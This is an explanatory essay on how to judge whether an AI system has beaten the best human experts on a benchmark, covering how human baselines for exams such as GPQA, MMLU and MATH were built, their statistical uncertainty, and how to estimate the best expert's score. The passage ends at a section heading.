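# How to tell whether an AI system has exceeded the best human experts on an exam

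## What would it mean for an AI to exceed the best human experts on an exam?

A benchmark is an exam for AI systems, made up of a fixed set of questions or problems. The best-known ones test language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on science, mathematics and programming. Exam makers often give the same questions to human experts so that readers can compare the scores. On GPQA, an exam of graduate-level science questions released in November 2023, GPT-4 scored 39% and human experts scored 70%. Two years later, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 scored 92%.

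AI systems have now beaten the published expert score on many exams. That score is usually an average, which gives little idea of how well the strongest expert would do. Beating an average is therefore not enough to show that an AI exceeds the best human experts.

### How an AI exam works

An exam is made up of items, each of which is one question or problem. The makers write an answer key that sets which answer counts as correct for each item, and a candidate's accuracy is the share of items on which its answer matches the key. In *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI describes the usual design as text-only tasks that a human expert can do in several hours, with answers that are easy to grade. A multiple-choice letter or a single number is easy to grade because a program can compare it with the key.

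Longer answers need a judge. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests AI models, marks free-form answers on one of its biology exams against a rubric, which lists the points an answer must and must not contain. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria they applied to the human contestants.

How an exam was made also affects its scores. Contamination means that exam items or their answers were in a model's training data, so a correct answer may be memorized. Adversarial filtering means that the exam's makers tested items on current AI models and kept only those the models got wrong, which guarantees low AI scores at first.

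Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so their scores depend on how many attempts they get. Pass@1 is the share of items that a model solves in a single attempt, and pass@k is the share that it solves at least once in k attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement of September 2026 reports both for an exam in reverse engineering, the work of reconstructing what a program does without its source code. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* cites some evidence that pass@k grows in proportion to the logarithm of k. A high pass@k needs careful reading because it counts a task as solved if any attempt is right, even if the model could not have identified which one.

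An exam can also become saturated, meaning that the best candidates score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) counts a benchmark as saturated when the scores of the top models (five, in its analysis) are within statistical error of each other and close to the benchmark's practical ceiling. It found saturation in 29 of 60 language-model benchmarks. The definition deliberately leaves out human scores, partly because human baselines are so often missing or inconsistent, and partly because models can pass the human level and still differ measurably among themselves. Conversely, models may have nearly equal scores at the top of an exam on which nobody knows what the best human would score.

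### Four marks that all go by the name of "human level"

A human baseline is a human score on an exam, used for comparison with an AI's score. "Human level" can refer to at least four different scores, and an invented exam shows how much they can differ.

Suppose ten experts each take the same 100-question exam. Their average score is 62, and the best score is 80. At least one expert gives the answer in the answer key on 93 of the questions. The key is wrong on 4 questions, so a candidate who was always right would score 96. An AI takes the exam and scores 80.

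| Mark | Score on the invented exam | The AI, at 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Average expert | 62 | 18 points above |
| Best individual expert | 80 | level |
| Pooled score of the ten experts | 93 | 13 points below |
| Attainable maximum | 96 | 16 points below |

The AI's developer could truthfully say that it beat the experts by 18 points, and a sceptic could truthfully reply that the experts beat it by 13.

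The pooled score is the share of items that at least one member of a group answered correctly. In the invented exam it is 93, which nobody scored alone. Ten experts working together might not reach it either, since on every item they would have to recognise which of them was right. The attainable maximum depends on the exam and its errors, not on people's ability. A candidate could score above 96 only by repeating some of the answer key's mistakes. The human ceiling, which matters most here, is the highest score that people could reach under stated conditions, and it lies between these marks. Its value is definite only once we also specify whether "people" means one person or a group.

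Published results rarely distinguish between these marks. The UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* states in a heading that models have "far surpassed PhD-level expertise" in chemistry and biology. The comparison is with people who have doctorates or equivalent experience, whose baseline scores were 48% on a chemistry exam and 38% on a biology exam. Baselines that low leave plenty of room for individual experts to score far higher. SecureBio uses a stricter mark in its April 2026 assessment of a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, where "100th percentile" means that the model outscored every specialist who took the exam.

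A score labelled "expert" can also combine the work of several people. *TasteVal* (2026), which measures AI systems' judgement in experimental research, builds its "expert baseline" from the best human attempt on each task, with at least two experts attempting each one. Different people may supply the best attempt on different tasks, so the baseline can be higher than any one of the 24 experts would have reached alone. This makes it closer to a pooled score than an individual one. Whether a model exceeds the experts can depend on whether the human results are pooled. In Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, one model scored 22%, which was above the average human team's 19% but below the 35% that the teams reached when pooled.

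General definitions of advanced AI differ in the same way. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale with steps at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentile of skilled adults and a last step above all humans (summarised in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, 2025). *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) instead defines superintelligence by comparison with groups, as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. An AI could reach the top step of the first scale and still fall far short of the second definition.

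### The claim as an inequality

Written out for individuals, the claim that an AI exceeds the best human experts on an exam is

T(AI) > T(best expert)

where T stands for a true score: the average that the same candidate would get over many equivalent sittings, each with fresh items of the same kind. The best expert is the person in the field with the highest true score, whether or not that person ever took the exam. Nobody observes either quantity. What people have is an observed score, from one sitting, and it depends in part on which items happened to come up and on the candidate's luck with them.

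*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats exam items as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of possible questions, and splits the score on each item into a mean and a random part. It gives the standard error of a candidate's score as √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the share of the n items answered correctly. The standard error of the difference between two candidates' scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate.

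On the invented exam, the best expert's score of 80 out of 100 has a standard error of 4 points. If the AI scores 84, the standard error of the difference is about 5.4 points, and the interval for the AI's lead runs from roughly −7 to +15. These results are consistent with the AI being either clearly better or clearly worse than the expert. The AI would have to score about 90 for the whole interval to be above zero.

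When both candidates have answered the same items, Miller recommends comparing them item by item, which is more precise. Hard items tend to be hard for everyone, and this shared difficulty cancels out. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of answers, the interval shrinks to about −3.5 to +11.5, which still includes zero. The gain may be smaller when comparing a person with a machine. The US standards agency NIST tested 22 language models on GPQA Diamond, the subset of GPQA that developers usually report, and found only a weak relation between the question writers' difficulty ratings and the questions' difficulty for the models. NIST's *New Report* of February 2026 suggests that different questions may be hard for people and for models, or that the writers' ratings may be wrong.

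The same publication distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider one. It is easier to show only that an AI beat a certain expert on these 100 items, but that result is weak evidence of how the two would compare on the next 100.

The best human score is harder to estimate than the AI's score. An AI can sit the same exam as often as its testers like. In Miller's worked example, with right-or-wrong items of evenly spread difficulty, averaging four runs halves the variance of the score, and no number of runs can remove more than two thirds of it. A person who sat the same exam four times would remember the questions. The best human score is also a maximum. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, mention a test in which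 an AI must match the top scorer of a human sample, and note that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify.

Standard errors deal with the luck of a sitting. They leave four larger doubts:

- Who sat the exam? Burnell and colleagues want a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. That suits their purpose, a profile of general human abilities, but the 99th percentile of such a sample may be far below a leading virologist on a virology exam.
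- How many sat it, and how much of it did they answer? SecureBio notes that specialists often receive only a subset of the questions. On one of its exams the sole specialist to outscore GPT-5.5 had answered two items.
- Is the answer key right? An error in the key can turn a correct answer into a lost point, for a person or a machine, and it lowers the score that even a perfect candidate could reach.
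- Were the conditions equal? Time, tools, preparation and incentives can all move a score. The makers of *TasteVal* gave people and AI systems the same time and computing budgets and the same AI model to write the code, and paid each expert to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand.

The first two doubts concern only the human score, while a faulty answer key or unequal conditions can change both the human and AI scores by different amounts. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI models, asks developers to publish much of what readers need to judge the comparison: the number of human participants, their qualifications and recruitment, the uncertainty of their scores, and any important differences between the human test and the AI's.

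### Why the distinction matters for risk and for forecasts

Some AI companies tie safeguards to levels of capability. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. A "Critical" model also needs safeguards during development. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk.

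The biological threshold is whether a model can meaningfully help a novice create severe harm. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, it had no definitive evidence that the model could give such help and applied the High safeguards as a precaution. Exam scores are only indirect evidence of this ability, and how to interpret them depends on which human score they are compared with. A model that beats the average specialist might replace advice that a novice could otherwise get only from a specialist. If it beats the best specialists, it might also help people who are already experts. SecureBio named planning by expert actors as its remaining concern about GPT-5.5.

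Forecasts of when AI will reach "human level" depend on which human score is used. Suppose AI scores on the invented exam match the average expert's today and rise by one point a month. They will reach the best expert's score in 18 months and the pooled score in 31, so two forecasters who agree on the trend can differ by more than a year about the date. Human scores can also change. Genewein and colleagues point out that people become more capable as their technology improves, so to keep the comparison fixed, they allow their imagined group of experts only the technology of 2010.

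### An exam score and professional competence

The inequality concerns scores on a given exam. The claim that an AI can do an expert's job needs separate evidence.

*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) distinguishes performance, which is how well a system does on a particular test, from capability, the underlying ability that produces the result. An exam measures performance directly. Inferring capability from the score depends on what psychologists call validity: whether the test measures the ability it is meant to measure, and whether the result predicts behaviour elsewhere. A test that is valid for one kind of candidate can be useless for another. Burden's example is a dog that scores zero on a written intelligence test, at least in part because it cannot read. An AI's score can instead overstate its ability. A high exam score may be good evidence of a human chemist's competence because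 people with that kind of knowledge usually also have years of laboratory experience, but a language model can have the knowledge without the experience.

The organisations that run these tests are mostly careful to distinguish exam knowledge from the ability to do the work. The AI Security Institute states that knowledge alone is far from enough for a model to match the laboratory support that PhD researchers give, and it separately tests whether models can write protocols and diagnose failed experiments. Burnell and colleagues call it critical to evaluate a system on the actual workflows it will be used in. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, one researcher tried this directly by giving AI systems pieces of the researcher's own work, including an interactive web interface for an economic model with more than forty parameters. The researcher counted a task as complete only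 if the result was something the researcher would want to use.

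## How do exam makers measure what experts can do?

Exam makers have measured human performance in different ways. Some paid crowd workers to take the exam, some recruited specialists, and some tested one outstanding person. One widely used exam has a published expert score even though its makers didn't test any experts.

### Crowd workers

The language exams of the late 2010s consisted of short reading tasks, such as deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. To measure human performance, their makers mostly used crowd workers, who do small online jobs for pay through platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. AI systems soon outscored these workers. By 2023 the human score ranked eighth on the leaderboard for SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tasks, and thirtieth on the one for SQuAD 2.0, an exam about Wikipedia passages.

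*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi, Declerck and colleagues, 2023) traces where these human scores came from (NLU is natural-language understanding). For most SuperGLUE tasks, the makers drew about 100 random items, gave each to five workers who had done well in a training round, and counted the majority's answer as the human answer. They paid these workers $23.75 an hour, while the 2,257 workers on ReCoRD, another of the ten tasks, earned about $3.60 an hour. The makers of the first SQuAD exam advised workers to finish five questions in two minutes, then marked one worker's answer against the others'.

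People and machines often did not answer the same items. On seven of the ten SuperGLUE tasks, the human score covers only part of the test set (just 3% on one task), while the AI systems had to answer every item. The human scores also combine individuals in different ways. Some use a majority vote, which can be more accurate than any one person. If five people each answer 80% of items correctly, independently of one another, their majority vote is right on 94%. On the word-meaning task, by contrast, the human score of 80% is a plain average of the scores on four samples, which ranged from 79% to 82%.

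Tedeschi and colleagues suspect that low pay reduced some of the human scores, since the machines had a large lead on ReCoRD. This remains a suspicion because they compared different tasks rather than the same task at two rates of pay. They had better evidence that some items were unclear. They gave six of the word-meaning items to 25 participants at a language technology conference in Copenhagen. On three of the six, most participants disagreed with the answer key.

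Tedeschi and colleagues also cite an earlier study of GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, in which Nangia and Bowman kept only the items on which all five human annotators agreed. This shifted the comparison in people's favour by more than three points on average. Tedeschi and colleagues take the shift as a sign that unclear items had lowered people's scores. But part of it may be an artefact, because selecting items on which people agree in itself raises the human score. The same problem affects GPQA Diamond.

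The critique concluded that there was no real evidence that language models had superhuman abilities, and that the available data could not show that they lacked them either. It contrasts language exams with chess, where IBM's Deep Blue had to play Garry Kasparov, and with the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, where IBM's Watson faced two of the strongest players. Crowd workers' scores can show whether ordinary adults can do a task, but they are a poor measure of what people can achieve on an exam that needs specialist knowledge.

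### An expert score without experts

The MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) exam has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected the questions from free online sources, including practice questions for real examinations. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) reported in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* that crowd workers scored 34.5%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

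"Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" gives 89.8% as the expert score, but no experts took the exam to produce that figure. It is an estimate based on the scores of real candidates at the 95th percentile of the examinations from which the questions came, with "an educated guess" where no such scores were available. For the US Medical Licensing Examination, the source of the "Professional Medicine" questions, the 95th-percentile score was around 87%.

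The method's one real advantage is that people who sit a licensing exam have usually studied for months and have a career at stake, which is a stronger incentive than researchers can offer. But the result doesn't describe any actual person, because a different candidate stands at the 95th percentile in each subject, and someone who does so in medicine is unlikely to do so in law, physics and the other 54 subjects as well. The 89.8% figure is therefore surely higher than one person could score on the whole exam, but it is lower than the best specialist in each subject would score, because one candidate in twenty does better than the 95th percentile.

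AI systems have since passed the expert figure. OpenAI's o1-preview model scored 92.3% in September 2024, and *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), published in Nature, describes scores above 90% as normal for current models. This small lead is weak evidence that AI systems outperform experts, because part of the expert figure is guesswork. If half of the subjects relied on guesses that were 5 points too low on average, the corrected expert score would be 92.3%, the same as o1-preview's.

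### A single gold medallist

Many of the same researchers released the MATH exam six months later, and this time they tested people. The exam has 12,500 problems from American school mathematics competitions, each with one final answer that a program can check. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) describes a rough comparison with people, in which six university students had one hour to solve 20 random problems, calculating by hand.

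A student who did not like mathematics solved 8 of the 20 problems, and one who was indifferent to it solved 13. Two who liked the subject solved 14 and 15. The top two each solved 18. One of them had a perfect score on a national school contest and had qualified several times for the US olympiad, and the other had won three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. People now quote the medallist's 90% as top human performance on MATH.

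This was at least an attempt to find the top of the human range, but a very small one. By the formula in the previous section, 18 out of 20 has a standard error of 6.7 points, and a 95% interval suited to small samples runs from about 70% to 97%. Twenty problems are too few to separate a triple gold medallist from a strong national competitor. The medallist also had only three minutes per problem, and the only mistakes were small arithmetic slips. Hendrycks and colleagues write that expert performance is "theoretically 100% given enough time", so the 90% is a score for working fast by hand rather than a general human ceiling.

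When OpenAI announced its o1 model in September 2024, it reported a score of 94.8% on MATH, which is higher than the medallist's score but well inside the interval around it. No one had yet found out how a medallist would do with a whole afternoon and several hundred problems. That was the more important question, but it lost its practical interest because OpenAI already regarded the exam as too easy to tell the best models apart.

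Figures like this one also change meaning when others reuse them. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group that has collected human baselines from the literature, lists the 90% as a human baseline for "MATH level 5", the hardest of the exam's five levels, but notes that the medallist's problems came from all levels. Comparing a model's score on the hardest problems with a person's score on problems from all levels favours the person.

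### Hired specialists: GPQA Diamond

GPQA had a far more careful design. Its makers paid PhD-level contractors to write questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four possible answers. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, explains that many experts reviewed each question and that they tried one another's questions, which let the makers confirm that the chemistry questions were hard for physicists. The answers from these experts, called validators, served as quality control and also became the published human baseline.

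According to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), validators working in their own field scored 65% on the full set of questions, or 74% after discounting mistakes that the experts recognised in retrospect. Skilled people from other fields scored 34%, although they could search the web freely and spent more than 30 minutes per question on average.

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab lists two expert scores for the 198 items of GPQA's Diamond subset: 81.2% for GPQA's own validators and 69.7% for PhD-level experts whom OpenAI recruited in 2024. The leading model in September 2026 scored 95.45%.

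| Expert score | Who answered | Items | The AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | GPQA's validators | full set | not comparable |
| 74% | the same, discounting admitted mistakes | full set | not comparable |
| 81.2% | GPQA's validators | Diamond | 14 points |
| 69.7% | OpenAI's recruits | Diamond | 26 points |

The 65% figure counts the experts' careless mistakes, while the 74% figure leaves them out. The higher figure is a fair guess at what the same experts would have scored with more care. However, an AI model's score is not adjusted in this way, so its careless errors count like any others.

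The rise from 65% to 81% also comes partly from how GPQA's makers chose the Diamond items. According to *GPQA Diamond*, a results page from the AI testing company Vals AI, these are the questions that the expert validators answered correctly and that at most one of three non-experts got right. Choosing items by the validators' answers and then scoring the validators on those same items inflates their score.

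A hypothetical 100-item exam shows how large the effect can be. Suppose any expert has an 80% chance of correctly answering each of 50 easier items and a 50% chance on each of 50 harder ones, for an average of 65%. Two validators answer every item, and the exam makers keep only those both got right. On average, that leaves 32 of the easier items (0.8² × 50) and 12.5 of the harder ones (0.5² × 50). The validators score 100% on the remaining items, but a new expert of the same ability would score about 72%. The selection has made the exam about 7 points easier for experts, and the gap of about 28 points between the validators and the new expert is due to the validators' luck.

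GPQA's actual rule cannot have been that strict, because the validators would then have scored 100% on Diamond. The makers must have included some questions that a validator answered wrongly, perhaps because the validator accepted the official answer after reading the explanation. Selection also seems to have strongly affected the non-experts' score, which falls from 34% on the full set to 21.9% on Diamond. These skilled people with web access did worse than blind guessing, most likely because the makers had removed many of the questions they got right.

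OpenAI's recruits did not help choose the items, and their score of 69.7% is much closer to the full-set average than to the validators' 81%. We would expect this if luck explains much of the validators' score, but OpenAI's recruits could also have been weaker, less motivated or working outside their specialities. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1, says that the company "recruited experts with PhDs" to answer the questions, but not how many there were, what their fields were, how long they had or what they could look up.

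A science blogger argues in *Improvement in reasoning performance of LLMs over time* (2026) that an AI that beats the experts' 69.7% need not be superhuman, because a biologist is not expected to do well on physics questions. The blogger supposes that each expert answered equal numbers of questions from all three fields and got everything right in their own field. That field would contribute 33.3 of the 69.7 points, and the other 36.4 would have to come from the remaining two thirds of the exam, which implies a score of about 55% there. On these assumptions, no AI could outscore an ordinary specialist in the specialist's own field.

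That is probably too generous to the specialists, since GPQA's validators answered questions in their own fields and were far from perfect. Still, the calculation shows how much the meaning of the 69.7% depends on a detail that OpenAI left out. The figure could describe people who are right about 70% of the time in their own subject, or people who are nearly always right in it and struggle elsewhere.

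Scores by field would help, but OpenAI published them only for its models, not for the experts. In a single attempt, o1 scored 92.8% in physics, 69.2% in biology, 64.7% in chemistry and 77.3% overall. Its overall score beat the experts' average, but it may well have scored lower than the chemists in chemistry. OpenAI wrote that the result did not make o1 more capable than a PhD "in all respects".

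Current models score high enough to remove most of the doubt about whether they outperform the average expert. On 1 September 2026, Vals AI ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first, at 95.45%, just ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 95.20%. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a similar results page, lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%. Vals AI no longer runs the exam on new models because it is saturated. Burnham dates the saturation to the winter of 2025.

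The AI scores are also much better documented than the human ones. Epoch AI compared the published GPQA Diamond score with the result of its own runs for the best model it had tested from each of eight developers. It found no significant difference for any of them, but nobody has checked the experts' scores in this way.

If the 198 questions are treated as a sample from a larger pool of similar ones, the standard error is about 1.5 points for a score of 95.45% and at most 2.8 points for the validators' 81.2%. The AI's lead of 14 points then has a 95% interval of roughly 8 to 20, so the best models beat the average expert even on the figure most favorable to experts. Readers can easily overestimate the margin, however, because Artificial Analysis introduces Diamond as a set of questions on which PhD experts reach 65%. That is the experts' score on the full set, and comparing it with GPT-6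 Astra's result suggests a lead of 31 points.

All four expert figures are averages over groups, not scores of the best individuals. The validators did not sit the whole exam, since each question went to experts in its own field and hardly anyone is an expert in all three. The nearest thing to a best individual on GPQA Diamond would be the strongest biologist, chemist and physicist, each answering the questions in their own subject. To match Gemini's score, they could miss only nine of the 198 questions between them.

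The blogger expects three experts together to answer every GPQA question correctly, in which case the exam could not detect superhuman ability. Errors in the answer key would probably keep even them a little below 100%. The published averages don't show whether experts could score that high. An average of 70% or 80% may come from a group in which everyone scores about the same, or from one in which a few people are almost always right and others are often wrong. Only each person's results in each field could show which is the case.

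### What a baseline report should contain

In 2023, Tedeschi and colleagues recommended that exam makers publish every participant's answers, so that others could work out the best and worst scores. They also wanted exam makers to report how many people took part, who they were, how the makers hired and trained them, and how much they were paid. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI models, includes similar requirements as criteria with two levels.

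| Part of the baseline | Minimum | Needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | number and qualifications | how the testers recruited them, and any likely bias |
| Results | summary statistics | statistical uncertainty, the reason for choosing these statistics, and differences from the AI's test |
| Conditions | time allowed and resources, such as web access | incentives, and time spent on a typical question |

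"Expert" can mean almost anything unless the report describes the people's training, and experts recruited from one research group may share its blind spots. Incentives matter because a person who makes no effort produces a low baseline, which makes the AI look more dangerous than it is.

The standard includes an example with invented numbers. Fifteen experts, all with PhDs in relevant fields, have eight hours to take the test and may use the web but not AI. They earn $200 an hour, with bonuses for scores above 60%, 70% and 80%. Their mean score is 62%, with a 95% confidence interval from 51.7% to 72.3%, and the report discloses that 13 of the 15 work in the United States. Base pay would total $24,000, a small sum for a company that trains frontier models.

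Even this exemplary report does not establish a human ceiling, because it gives an interval for the uncertainty of the mean but not the highest score that any of the fifteen achieved. *STREAM (ChemBio)* expects the mean and the maximum to be the most informative statistics for AI models, but a developer could apparently earn full credit for a human baseline by reporting only the mean.

A developer may also omit the human baseline if it explains why. One acceptable reason is that earlier models have already scored substantially above human experts, so the comparison would no longer be informative. This exception is reasonable when testing whether a model has reached the level of an ordinary specialist, but it also means testers may stop measuring people just when the best experts' scores begin to matter.

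The informal MATH test does surprisingly well against these criteria. Hendrycks and colleagues reported the number of participants, a description of each, the time limit, the ban on calculators and all six individual scores. OpenAI's announcement of its GPQA baseline would not meet the minimum for conditions, or for participants, because it does not say how many there were. OpenAI broke no rule, since the standard appeared a year later and covers a different kind of test, but its 69.7% remains one of the most quoted human scores in AI. Such gaps are common. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 visual benchmarks and found that 49 had a human baseline and only one stated a time limit.

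In October 2025, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), who had helped write the standard, compared developers' own reports with it in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* They chose the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro because these were among the most detailed available. All three reports dated from spring 2025, before the standard. In most cases two analysts rated each test separately before the group settled on a verdict, and the companies could object before publication.

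Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by one or more of the three reports, but only eight were ever met in full, and seven were not met at all. Coverage of any single test was lower. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for its best-documented test, the Opus 4 report 11 of 23, and the Gemini report 5 of 19. No report included an example question or specified what results would have changed its conclusions. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is tiny and the ratings involve judgement, so the exact counts matter less than the fact that each company published details the others left out.

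Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved but not how it compared with people. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from the published literature for the six tests. Gemini scored higher than the experts on three, and on the other three the difference was plausibly within the margin of error. Reed and colleagues disclose that their comparison is flawed on the Virology Capabilities Test, because the experts had to identify every correct statement in a list, whereas Gemini had only to pick one correct answer, which is considerably easier.

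## How good might the best expert be when only a few were tested?

Even if an exam maker publishes every expert's score, as the critics of the early baselines wanted, the highest score is a misleading guide to the human ceiling. The top scorer in a small group was probably lucky as well as able, and would probably score lower on new questions. But the best expert in the profession probably never sat the exam, which would put the ceiling for an individual above the top scorer's true score.

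### A worked example

In a hypothetical profession of 1,000 people, true scores on an exam follow a normal distribution with a mean of 65% and a standard deviation of 8 points, so about two thirds of the people have true scores between 57% and 73%. An exam maker picks ten of them at random and gives each 50 items.

Luck comes first. By the formula in the first section, the standard error of an average expert's score on 50 items is

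√(0.65 × 0.35/50) ≈ 6.7 points

Luck and ability vary independently, so their variances add. The observed scores are therefore more spread out than the experts' abilities, with a standard deviation of √(8² + 6.7²), or about 10.5 points.

The next step is to find how far the highest of ten scores tends to lie above the mean. Let E(m) be the average value of the highest of m random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The exact formula is

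E(m) = m ∫ z φ(z) Φ(z)^(m − 1) dz

where φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z and Φ(z) is the share of the distribution below z. It weights each value z by the chance that one draw lands there and the other m − 1 fall below it. The integral needs a computer for large m, but Φ⁻¹((m − 0.375)/(m + 0.25)) comes within 0.02 of it for the values used here. E(10) is 1.54, so

expected top observed score = 65 + 1.54 × 10.5 ≈ 81%

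How much of that 16-point lead over the average is ability? The answer depends on the exam's reliability, the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from real differences between people:

reliability = 8²/(8² + 6.7²) ≈ 0.58

expected true score = mean + reliability × (observed score − mean) = 65 + 0.58 × 16 ≈ 74%

Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage. About 9 points of the lead reflect ability and 7 reflect luck. The result is an estimate, and a 95% interval for this person's true score runs from about 64% to 85%.

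The last step concerns the 990 people who stayed at home. E(1,000) is 3.24, and since the question is now about true scores, the relevant standard deviation is 8 points:

expected best true score in the profession = 65 + 3.24 × 8 ≈ 91%

| Quantity in the example | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Average expert's true score | 65% |
| True score of the top scorer among the ten | 74% |
| Best true score among the ten | 77% |
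| Top observed score among the ten | 81% |
| Best true score among all 1,000 | 91% |

The second and third rows differ because the person with the highest score is not always the ablest of the ten.

An AI with a true score of 78% would probably be about 4 points better than the top-scoring expert, even though the headline would be that the best expert won, 81 to 78. It would also be slightly better than we would expect the most able of the ten to be. But it would be 13 points worse than the best of the 1,000 people in the profession, about 50 of whom could beat it.

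### More items reduce luck, and more experts extend the search

If each of the ten experts answers 200 items instead of 50, the standard error falls to 3.4 points and the reliability rises to 0.85. The expected top score drops to 78%, and the top scorer's expected true score rises to 76%. Luck then adds only about 2 points to the top score, but a gap of about 15 points remains between the top scorer and the best of the 1,000, and only testing more people can close it.

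Very short exams have the opposite problem, as with the specialist who outscored GPT-5.5 on two items. In the imaginary profession, a two-item exam has a reliability of about 0.05, so someone who got both items right would have an estimated true score of 67%, barely above the average. It is technically correct to count such a person as undefeated, but their score is almost no evidence that any human can beat the model.

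Luck also inflates a baseline that takes the best of two or more experts' attempts, as *TasteVal* does for each task. If two equally good experts' scores vary only by luck and follow a normal distribution, the better score is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the distribution's mean. Averaging over many tasks does not remove this bias, because it is upward on every task. An AI given one attempt per task would therefore have to be better than the experts to match the baseline. A cautious exam maker may want a baseline this high, but readers should know that it is partly due to luck.

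### Where the normal assumption fails

The 91% figure depends far more than the 74% figure on the assumption that scores are normally distributed. The formula can even predict scores above 100%. For a profession of a million people with the same mean and spread, it predicts a best true score of 104%. Real scores bunch up near the highest attainable score, so the formula tends to overestimate there. The standard error also changes with the score, from 6.7 points at 65% to 4.2 points at 90%.

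The opposite failure is harder to notice. A profession may include a few people who are far better than a bell curve predicts, perhaps because they invented the methods that the exam covers. If ten of the 1,000 experts belong to this elite group, a random sample of ten misses all of them 90% of the time. The ten observed scores would then look normal, with no sign of the elite group.

The worked example assumed the width of the bell curve, but ten people are too few to measure it, even if the bell curve is the right shape. Suppose their observed scores have a standard deviation of 10.5 points. A 95% interval for the standard deviation of observed scores across the whole profession runs from about 7 to 19 points. After removing the variation due to luck, the standard deviation of true scores could be anywhere from 2.5 to 18 points. The estimated best of 1,000 could then be as low as 73% or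 as high as the exam permits.

By comparison, the size of the profession matters little. Doubling it from 1,000 to 2,000 people raises the expected best score by only about 1.5 points, so a rough guess at the number of experts is enough.

The calculation also assumes a random sample, so it doesn't account for how the experts were recruited. Exam makers recruit people who are willing to come, and the leaders of a field may be the least willing to spend a day on somebody else's exam. If exam makers instead seek out prizewinners, the best of ten might be close to the best of 1,000.

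A random sample of m of a profession's N members has an m/N chance of including the best one, whether or not scores follow a bell curve. For ten people out of 1,000, that is 1%.

### How to test an AI against the best expert

Miller's item-by-item comparison is well suited to testing an AI against a particular expert. Only the items on which exactly one of them is right affect the result. If the AI alone is right on a items and the expert alone on b, out of n, then the AI's lead is (a − b)/n and its standard error is

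√(a + b − (a − b)²/n)/n

In a hypothetical 50-item exam, the AI and the expert both answer 33 items correctly and both miss 5. The AI alone is right on 9 and the expert alone on 3, so the AI scores 84% and the expert 72%. The AI's 12-point lead has a standard error of 6.7 points, which gives a 95% interval from about −1 to +25 points. Ignoring the pairing of answers by item would widen the interval to −4 to +28. With 200 items and the same proportions, the paired interval narrows to between 5 and 19 points, and the AI's lead is clear.

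This comparison is fair only if luck played no part in choosing the expert. Picking the top scorer and then reusing the same answers includes that person's luck in the human score. To avoid this, the exam maker in the example would invite the top three or four of the ten experts to a second round with new questions and count only the second-round scores. The original top scorer should drop from 81% to about 74%. Someone who scores 81% again is probably very good.

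The same rule applies to the AI, because luck also inflates the score when a developer tries a dozen models or prompts and reports the best result. The effect is usually smaller for AI because models can answer many items many times. The developer should choose the model and prompt before the second round and not change them.

A convincing second round needs many items, especially if the AI's lead is small. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends choosing the sample size for a human baseline with power calculations, which give the number of observations needed to detect a difference of a given size. Suppose the AI's true lead is 5 points, and one candidate is right and the other wrong on about a quarter of the items, as above. The exam then needs about 750 items for an 80% chance that the interval excludes zero. At ten minutes each, that is 125 hours of work for every finalist. With a 12-point lead,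 the exam would need only about 130 items.

This procedure can show that an AI beats the best experts who took part. To say anything about the rest of the profession, the exam maker must either search thoroughly for its best experts or limit the claim to a proportion, such as "at most 5% of specialists could do better".

### The Virology Capabilities Test

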